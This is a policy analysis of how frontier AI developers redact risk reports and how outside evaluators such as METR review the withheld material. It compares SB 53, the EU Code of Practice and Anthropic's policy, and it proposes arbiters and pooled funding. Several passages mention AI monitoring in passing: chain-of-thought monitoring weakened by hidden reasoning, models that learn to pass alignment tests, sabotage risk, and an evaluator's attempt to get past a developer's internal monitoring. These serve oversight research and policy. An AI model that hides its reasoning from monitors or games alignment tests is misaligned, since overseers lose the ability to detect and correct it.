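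| Rule | Commercial information it protects | Does it weigh the public benefit? | What readers learn about a gap | Who still gets the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Sensitive commercial information" | Yes | Nothing specific | Trusted actors such as the home government, "as appropriate" |
| SB 53 | Trade secrets | No | The character of each redaction and the reason for it | Nobody automatically; the company keeps the original for five years |
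| EU Code of Practice | Sensitive commercial information | Not expressly | Nothing specific | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy | Proprietary information, including trade secrets | Only when outsiders review the redactions | That each redaction exists, usually with a brief reason | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers in some cases |

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A small commercial loss therefore does not justify withholding an important fact. The wording is less clear about whether any increase in risk justifies withholding information, or only an increase that outweighs the benefit. The second reading is better, because almost any detail about a safeguard could slightly help someone get around it.

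Each company weighs the harm disclosure would do to its business against the benefit to the public, and it naturally knows more about the harm than the benefit. Belfield suggests asking researchers and civil society groups, as well as companies, which information is too sensitive to publish.

SB 53 replaces the Seoul rule's weighing with a list. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This is narrower than the Seoul rule in that ordinary business information has no exemption of its own unless it is a trade secret. But it is much broader in that a company can redact a trade secret from the public document even if it is the main evidence that a model is dangerous.

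The company must describe each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, and most commercial reasons for secrecy will have expired by the end of that period. But the law does not require the company to publish the original then, and does not assign any agency to read it in the meantime. An unjustified redaction could presumably make the document non-compliant and lead to a fine. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), warns developers against redacting so much that their disclosures become less useful.

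A company can avoid much of this by leaving information out of the document, so that it has no redactions to explain. SB 53 allows this because it requires only summaries of risk assessments. Anthropic's one-sentence account of its staff survey in February was an omission of this kind. The ban on misleading statements would cover the worst cases, but a rule on redaction should be paired with one that requires companies to list any important evidence they left out.

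The EU's Code of Practice lets companies omit sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards from the public summary of a Model Report, but the AI Office receives the full report. Under the AI Act, officials must protect the trade secrets they receive and should request only what they strictly need. These protections largely remove commercial sensitivity as an excuse for keeping evidence from the regulator, but they don't help members of the public who doubt the summary.

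Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for withholding information: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company says it may have other reasons, which weakens the list. The legal ground also covers contracts with third parties, whereas SB 53's covers only federal and state law. A company could therefore give itself a legal reason to withhold information by signing a confidentiality clause. SB 53 has a smaller gap of this kind, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

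Anthropic has used a stricter test in some of its reports. Anthropic (2025) said in a pilot report that it had withheld commercially sensitive text only where releasing it was not justified by "any commensurate public benefit". It applied almost the same test to its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The standard for withholding dangerous information loosened slightly between the two reports, from text that would "directly" increase the risk of misuse to text that would increase it at all. The policy itself commits Anthropic to minimising redactions, but it does not make the commercial ground depend on the public benefit and leaves that question to outside reviewers.

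The most useful part of the policy is its definition of "significantly redacted". A report meets it if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree. The definition depends on how important the missing information is rather than how much is missing, so redacting one decisive test result could be enough, while redacting a hundred supplier names might not be.

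The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether a report counts as heavily redacted. Employees who have read the full version can object. A heavily redacted report automatically gets outside review only if it also covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If it covers only less capable models, outside review is required only if the Trust requests it, and that review may be private.

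Anthropic says its justifications will often be "very high-level". The contents page of Anthropic's February report, for instance, lists one appendix only as redacted, without revealing its subject. A short notice can be much more informative without giving anything away:

> We have removed two paragraphs about a failure in our internal monitoring. We did this for public safety, because the weakness still exists. The failure makes us less confident in our rating of misalignment risk. We will publish an account of it by 1 June, or explain why we still cannot.

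A reader of this notice knows which conclusion to doubt and when to ask again.

### Does secrecy slow a dangerous race?

Developers have a serious argument that some information is dangerous to share because it is commercially valuable. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models at half the cost, publishing the method would help every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards. According to thezvi's review of the August report, Anthropic says it speeds up AI development elsewhere because its research spreads to other companies and its products show investors what is possible and profitable. Anthropic also worries that others will train on its models' answers and copy the models' abilities without the safeguards.

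The argument for withholding commercially sensitive information is much stronger for methods than for results. A competitor can use a training recipe immediately, but learning that a rival's model failed a safety test does not help it build anything. Results are harder to classify when they show that an approach works. A report that AI has doubled the speed of a rival's research might persuade a company's board to spend another billion dollars on automation, even if the report contains no technical details.

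The argument also benefits the company making it, since the secrecy that slows a race also protects the leader's advantage, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. One way to test it is to see who else the company withholds the evidence from. Fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from a government or a reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential.

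Critics reply that companies often withhold the facts that would show how dangerous their work is. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to verify developers' safety claims. It proposes better documentation of how companies manage risk, which it says should make development safer and cheaper.

The speed of AI research is the hardest case because it matters for both risk assessment and commercial advantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, found most informative on this subject, citing the risk of accelerating other developers. Some of that evidence may well have described methods that competitors could copy.

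But secrecy about methods cannot justify a vague headline figure. In its public August report, Anthropic said only that its research was not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Still, a reader of the public version could have imagined a figure of 1.3. Publishing "just under two, and possibly above it" would have informed the public much better and given competitors very little they could use.

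Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), place redaction in a larger pattern. Drawing on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, they describe four ways in which companies can obstruct the understanding of risk:

- They influence which research takes place and how, so that awkward evidence may never exist.
- They control who sees the evidence, inside the company as well as outside.
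- They shape how people interpret the evidence and whether they trust it.
- They avoid or limit their acknowledgement of a risk.

Redaction rules deal mainly with companies withholding results they already have. A company that expects to publish every bad result could still run fewer tests, and so have nothing to redact. A company could also publish a worrying result in full but surround it with reasons not to believe it.

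Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of policy. Governments could limit confidentiality protections, improve scientific oversight, move risk assessment outside the company, require experiments, protect people who report risks, change the rules on liability and immunity, or expand legal privileges. Some of these have partly opposing effects. Limiting confidentiality makes more evidence public, while a legal privilege can keep some evidence out of court so that staff feel free to investigate.

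Limits on confidentiality work best when combined with required testing. If a government limits confidentiality without requiring any tests, it may discourage companies from looking for danger. If it requires tests but lets companies keep the results secret, few people will see the evidence. A legal privilege could reasonably protect a frank internal discussion of why a filter failed, but not the fact that it failed.

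### Testing five facts

A company can decide what to withhold by asking four questions about each fact. Would it change a reader's conclusion about the risk? What would a competitor gain from it? Would a range, a delay or a summary solve the problem? Who else could see the full version? The question about risk should come first, because a company needs little justification to withhold a fact that wouldn't change the conclusion but a strong reason to withhold one that could.

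Training compute helps outsiders check a company's predictions and determines which laws apply, but it is rarely enough to establish how dangerous a model is. Competitors can use it to estimate costs. For example, if training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, it used about 35 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million.

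If the company instead publishes a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the estimated cost could be anywhere from $14 million to $139 million. This is not much use to a rival, but readers can see that the model is above the EU's threshold and below that of the American states. The company can give the exact figure to the AI Office. Jared Kaplan similarly gave an upper limit, not an exact figure, when he said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

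A model's architecture, meaning the design of its network, is much more valuable to competitors than to the public, because it usually reveals little about risk. Anthropic's policy lists architecture, cost and size as examples of proprietary details that outside reviewers may not publish. Architecture can matter to risk, though, if it affects whether people can supervise the model. Anthropic relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and a design that let the model do much more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken that safeguard.

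In that case, the company should publish how the design affects risk but keep the design itself private. It could say that the new model does more hidden reasoning than the last one, that monitoring therefore catches less, and that this has raised the risk rating. Outside reviewers and the AI Office could examine the design itself. Other developers would need to know about the monitoring problem, but not how to build the model.

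A staff survey on whether AI is speeding up research can change the risk conclusion, as METR showed when it examined Anthropic's survey of sixteen people. The company should immediately publish the question, the possible answers and the number of people who chose each one, because a competitor gains almost nothing from them. Written comments may describe tools and working methods that a rival could copy, so the company can publish a summary and show the originals to a reviewer. In a small team, it should also avoid linking answers to job titles, though the reason is privacy rather than commercial sensitivity.

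If the survey asks for a number, such as how many times faster staff now work, the company may prefer to publish a range. The range should be narrow enough to show roughly where the estimate lies. For example, "between 1.75 and 2.25" shows that the figure is close to two without revealing the exact estimate, whereas "below 2" doesn't show how close it is.

A safeguard's failure rate will often change the conclusion too. Competitors might use it in their marketing, but that harm would come from customers learning the truth, so it should not count. Public safety is a stronger reason to withhold it, but this applies mostly to the method of attack, not the rate. Anthropic has published comparable figures without obvious harm. These include the rates at which a model's reasoning was exposed to grading during training, which thezvi quotes as 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.27% for Claude Opus 4.8.

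A wide range would not be enough here. "Under 5%" could mean 0.1% or 4.9%, and over 100 independent attempts an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and more than a 99% chance at the higher one. A company that has not yet fixed a weakness could delay publishing the exact rate for a few weeks, provided it raises its public risk rating at once and gives the full results to the government.

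A company may withhold a customer's name because competitors might use it to approach the customer, or because a contract may require secrecy. The name normally doesn't affect the risk conclusion, and a description such as "a large European bank" is enough for almost any reader. Anthropic gives the organisations it works with as an example of what it redacts from Risk Reports.

A developer should disclose more about customers who have special access. Suppose it exempts a laboratory from its biological filters, and the laboratory then loses control of its account. The number of exempt customers, what kind of organisations they are and how the developer vets them now all affect the risk. The developer should share those details with the public and give the laboratory's name to the government. It can prepare for this by reserving the right, in every contract for special access, to identify the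 customer to regulators, so that it can't later cite the contract as a reason to withhold the name.

The company also has to check facts in combination, since several facts that are harmless alone can together reveal a secret. If it withholds its training compute but announces that 50,000 chips ran for 30 days, anyone can calculate that it used 36 million chip-hours, almost exactly the figure from the compute example. Once the number of chips and the length of the run are public, the company has little reason to keep the total secret.

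### Making companies prove their claims

All of these answers depend on the company applying the questions honestly. In medicine, a public agency checks what companies withhold. When the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports behind a medicine, the manufacturer can propose redactions but has to justify them. The agency can reject a proposal if, for example, the information is already public or the company has not explained how its release would cause harm. The agency also presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential.

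In the first year of publication, redactions for commercial reasons remained on only a tiny fraction of the pages. This suggests that a regulator can publish very detailed evidence about a valuable product while protecting some secrets. The agency may still have made some wrong decisions, since one redacted page could contain an important fact. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a patent often protects a medicine even after its formula is public, while an AI company may have no comparable protection for its training methods. Details of a failed bioweapon filter would also be more useful to an attacker than clinical results are.

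California already uses a similar approach for other industries. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 57020*, a manufacturer that considers some requested information a trade secret must still give it to the state agency, identify the secret portion in writing and provide documentation. Another rule reproduced by Counsel Stack requires businesses to file their inventories in full, even if these contain trade secrets, and the agency then protects the parts they have marked. California Health and Safety Code's *Section 78485* (2022) makes information available to the public unless the company identified it as a trade secret when submitting it or another law exempts it.

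Applied to AI, these rules would reverse SB 53's approach. Instead of keeping the unredacted risk assessment in its own files for five years, a developer would send it to the state, marking each sensitive passage and giving a reason for withholding it. The developer would also have to explain why giving a range or delaying publication would not work, and say when the reason for secrecy would end. After checking separately for dangerous information, officials would publish whatever the developer had not marked or could not justify withholding. An official who rejected a claim should give the developer a short time to appeal before publication, because a trade secret released by mistake cannot be made secret again.

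This would take expert staff and secure systems, and a single leak could do more damage than many unnecessary redactions. The agency would also need a way to make developers cooperate. A drug company needs permission to sell its medicine, so it has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks that leverage, since developers can release models without the office's approval.

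## Outside reviewers who see the withheld material

Where officials lack the power to see the evidence a company withholds, outside reviewers invited by the company are often the only people who can compare that evidence with its public reports. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A reviewer can read that material and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's, so it matters who chose the reviewer and who could change the text.

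### From the invitation to the published review

When choosing reviewers, Anthropic looks for expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out people who hold equity in the company. By October 2026 it was working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Because a company chooses its own reviewers, it can favour those it expects to be gentle, and outsiders may never learn whom it turned down.

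The two sides then sign a confidentiality agreement, which settles what the reviewer may publish and how they must protect what they read. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Having reviewers work on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff at Anthropic now do, should reduce this risk because fewer confidential files have to leave the company.

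Outside reviewers get widely varying amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Six METR employees can now use internal tools at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reviewer who sees only the company's argument can find flaws in its reasoning, but will probably miss evidence that the company overlooked or left out.

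Reviewers have questions after reading the material, and the company may answer them with further evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on unpublished material that Anthropic had supplied for the review, as well as some it had shared during earlier work.

The reviewer then writes a draft, which the company checks for factual errors and confidential details. Reviewers are most exposed to pressure at this point, because a correction the company requests can also soften what the draft says. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR signed off on the final text. Such exchanges often improve a document, but readers can't see what changed unless the reviewer tells them. In May, METR showed readers the changes by publishing both its original review and its updated one, with an appendix on the differences,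 and it recommended that people read the original.

Before publication, the company can redact whatever the agreement allows. METR now has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text, which helps readers tell whether a review lacks detail because of redactions or because the review itself was thin.

### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

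Outside review of a heavily redacted report becomes compulsory once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the two ways to cross it. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that its research was not yet twice as fast, but METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

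METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it made little practical difference, because METR was reviewing the report anyway. But a company less willing to be reviewed could settle on an estimate just below the threshold, such as 1.97, and avoid the duty to get a review. It would be safer to require a review whenever the company's own range of plausible estimates includes the threshold.

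Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers answer four questions about redactions, covering scope, justification, balance and materiality. Suppose a company has removed a paragraph about an unrepaired weakness in its monitoring. To judge the scope, a reviewer would check whether the company removed only the method of getting past the monitor or also the fact that the weakness exists. The redaction is justified if the method would help an attacker, and balanced if that danger outweighs what the public loses from not seeing it. It is material if a reader who knew about the weakness would rate the risk higher. Even a justified redaction can be material, and the reviewer should then warn readers that the public version does not contain enough to support its conclusion.

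In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged its redactions against four criteria, including scope. These criteria were of little use in May, because the section on automated research contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. The section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, such as internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest of that evidence. Reviewers should therefore apply the four criteria to omissions as well as redactions.

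Reviews have also come out late. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th. The review of the misalignment section followed 67 days later, and the review of automated research 83 days later, on 5 November. By then the report's description of the models was 113 days old, and Anthropic's next report could have been due in just over a week. But in the 2025 pilot, METR worked from drafts, so its questions could improve the report before the public relied on it.

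### How the terms changed

The pilot concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the people using them. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report with and without the redactions, then answered further questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

In its spring 2026 assessment, METR had access to the most capable internal models at four companies, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report explicitly said so. A statement like this is very useful to readers and does the company no harm.

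The older agreements nevertheless gave Anthropic a great deal of power. For the review of the August misalignment section, it could redact any passage or stop publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer who expects a veto may leave out the most provocative finding.

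In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

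Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

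A ban on working with more than one company at once would be reasonable for individuals but harmful for whole organisations. While some METR staff were at Anthropic, METR was also publishing work on OpenAI, including its account of a three-week attempt to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring. Very few groups can do this work, and a group that has reviewed several companies can tell which has unusually weak safeguards. Having a company employee watch is a subtler problem, because staff may be less candid in an interview with a colleague in the room.

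Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its new terms for METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic also mentioned that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to "partner" with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while giving them very little access and no right to publish, so the value of the pledge depends almost entirely on the individual contracts.

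In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

| Review | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
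|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final version |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions |
| METR on the speed of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Too early to judge |

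Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto, and a great deal once METR controlled its own conclusions. There was much more to remove in the second case because METR had seen a large amount of sensitive research data rather than one internal report, so the increase does not mean that the company became more secretive. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because the most cautious company could have the fewest by showing its reviewers nothing secret.

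OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could be harmless or very important, depending on how long the delay can last. Two weeks would give the company time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. An open-ended delay would work much like a veto, especially for a warning about a model the company is about to release. The agreements should set a maximum delay, and assessors should publish the date they finished their draft.

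### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what an outsider can learn inside a frontier developer and how much of it they can make public. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

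Anthropic gave METR more information than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date an unreleased model became available to most employees. With that date, METR could place the model on the same timeline as publicly known models.

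Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Over one year, that range runs from about sixteen months of progress at the old pace to three years.

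The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

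Using models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, and the company may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is now making two years of progress in one, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another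 thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

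These findings affect how to apply Anthropic's policy, because a doubling of progress crosses the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. In its own review, METR says only that this was plausible for the July models. The two positions are compatible, since the assessment covers October, but outsiders need the evidence to decide between them.

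### What readers could still check

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative for them. To show readers what was missing, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together with the rest of the assessment, it leaves readers in roughly this position:

| Question | What readers can see | What they cannot see |
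|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The benchmark trend, its margin of error and the results of other analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of this is due to AI? | METR's guess of 80%, researchers' comments and the staff polls | Figures for each stage of training |
| Will it continue? | METR's reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

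Readers can check the benchmark argument reasonably well. They can object that 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9, or that a slow period in 2025 makes the comparison unfair. They can also compare the trend with the scores of public models. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely, so a reader who doubts those scores could reasonably reject much of the argument.

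Nobody outside can check how METR weighed the redacted evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to put it together. This makes the redactions more serious, because the public can see neither the data nor how experts could reasonably disagree about what it means. If the hidden evidence had been a single clear measurement, a competent reviewer could have read it and reported the answer.

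Mowshowitz suspects that METR's withheld case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. That may be right, since METR found the withheld evidence more informative. But informative evidence can narrow an estimate without raising it, and METR's estimate of about two is almost the same as the public benchmark figure. Readers cannot tell how much the withheld evidence changed METR's view. METR could have shown this by publishing two estimates, one based on everything it saw and one based only on what it could publish. It did something similar in May, when it said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

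Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

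### Should the evidence itself be public?

Writing in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a reviewer's judgement is a poor substitute for the evidence. An auditor normally compares what a company has done with an accepted standard, as when a financial auditor checks whether it recorded its income according to the accounting rules. Cotra thinks no such standard exists for the danger of losing control of AI. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it.

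Companies' claims about this danger are also too general for anyone to verify. If a company says its monitoring is adequate, a reviewer has to decide what "adequate" means, and two competent reviewers could give different answers. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to spend less time verifying claims and more time producing concrete evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers would then have to trust the outsiders not to lie, but would not have to agree with their judgement.

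Publication would let companies learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to repeat it. Cotra says that people have tried sharing such evidence privately between laboratories and found it very difficult, and that researchers mostly learn about competitors from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could join the debate. The public could also judge the reviewers, since even one who was careless or friendly to the company would have to show their work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the October terms that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

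Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary and that reviewers have limited time. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as METR could, a standard the November assessment fell well short of.

Anthropic replies that giving a few people deep access is the best available compromise, because full publication would help attackers and rivals. The sharpest disagreement is over rivals copying what they read, which Cotra wants and Anthropic fears. Both can be right, because they are mostly talking about different information. A competitor that copies a better way to monitor its agents makes the world safer, but one that copies a more efficient training method may build dangerous models sooner.

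Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and misbehaviour, which Anthropic could often publish once it had repaired any weakness. Anthropic's reply is strongest for the evidence about algorithms and bottlenecks that it removed in November, because a rival could use a list of the obstacles slowing its research to decide exactly where to spend money. Even so, the company could have allowed publication of a range for the rate of algorithmic progress, or promised to publish the exact figure after a year. Its reply also depends on rivals not already having the withheld information. If two other laboratories had the same method, hiding it would keep only the public uninformed, and a reviewer who works at several companies might be the only person able to notice.

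### Who pays, and who can shut the door

Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The agreement for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation was also unpaid. METR has other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. This removes the most familiar conflict of interest in auditing, which is that a reviewer who gives bad news may lose a client.

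A reviewer can still depend on the company for access, which is harder to replace than money. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In a small example of this dependence, Anthropic dropped one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, Bot Mutiny reports. METR was supposed to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bad answer would have been embarrassing, and METR could only tell readers that the check had not happened.

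Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent enough, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. According to the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

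METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. It publicly rejected Anthropic's argument in May, and in November it said that Anthropic's phrase "less than two" was less informative than "roughly two". A captured reviewer would probably have kept quiet about both. Gyges's criticism about authority is stronger, as the abandoned compute check shows. METR's good behaviour is also weak evidence of how the next reviewer will behave. So far, the findings that companies have allowed outsiders to publish have mostly been that the risk was low. The harder test will come when a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the company stands to lose billions of dollars.

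### Making reviewers harder to ignore

Pooled funding would separate the reviewer from the company it reviews. Each developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and an independent board would assign the reviewers. The cost would be small. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take eight to nine person-years annually, or about $4 million if each person-year cost $500,000. METR does not charge, so the main gain there would be that the board, not Anthropic, chose it. A commercial firm such as Accenture would also no longer need to please a client.

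The board could also restrict which jobs reviewers take afterwards. Barring them from joining the reviewed company for a year would give them less reason to impress it, and barring them from joining its rivals would make them less likely to carry secrets there. The second restriction would address the fear that Reuters described without putting an employee in every interview. Both would make recruiting harder, since the people who understand frontier models best can earn far more at the companies that build them. The fund would probably have to pay reviewers for the year they spend waiting.

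Funding does not guarantee access, however, and government reviewers have an advantage there because a legislature can give them a legal right to it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. This could get the withheld evidence to elected officials quickly, but a committee might leak it, and few members could interpret estimates of algorithmic progress. A permanent team of specialists would do better, since it could keep working after an awkward finding and insist on the compute check that Anthropic dropped. But officials can also keep secrets from the public, sometimes for longer than a company would, so the law should also require them to publish their conclusions and say how far these depend on classified or confidential evidence.

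An arbiter would help with the narrower problem of disputed redactions. METR could tell readers that it disagreed with a redaction, but Anthropic made the final decision. Under a fairer agreement, the reviewer could send a disputed passage to an arbiter approved in advance by both sides and allowed to read everything. The company would have to explain what a competitor or attacker could do with the passage, and the reviewer would explain which conclusion depended on it. Within two weeks, the arbiter would publish the passage, approve a less precise version or keep it secret until a fixed date.

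Suppose a reviewer wants to report that a company's algorithms became 6.2 times more efficient in a year, and the company wants to remove the sentence. The arbiter might allow "between five and eight times", which would let readers check the reviewer's reasoning without giving a rival the exact figure, but keep the training method behind the improvement secret. Some cases would be harder, because METR found that it could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. The company would have to accept the arbiter before the review began, since it would have little reason to agree once the reviewer had found something the company wanted to remove.
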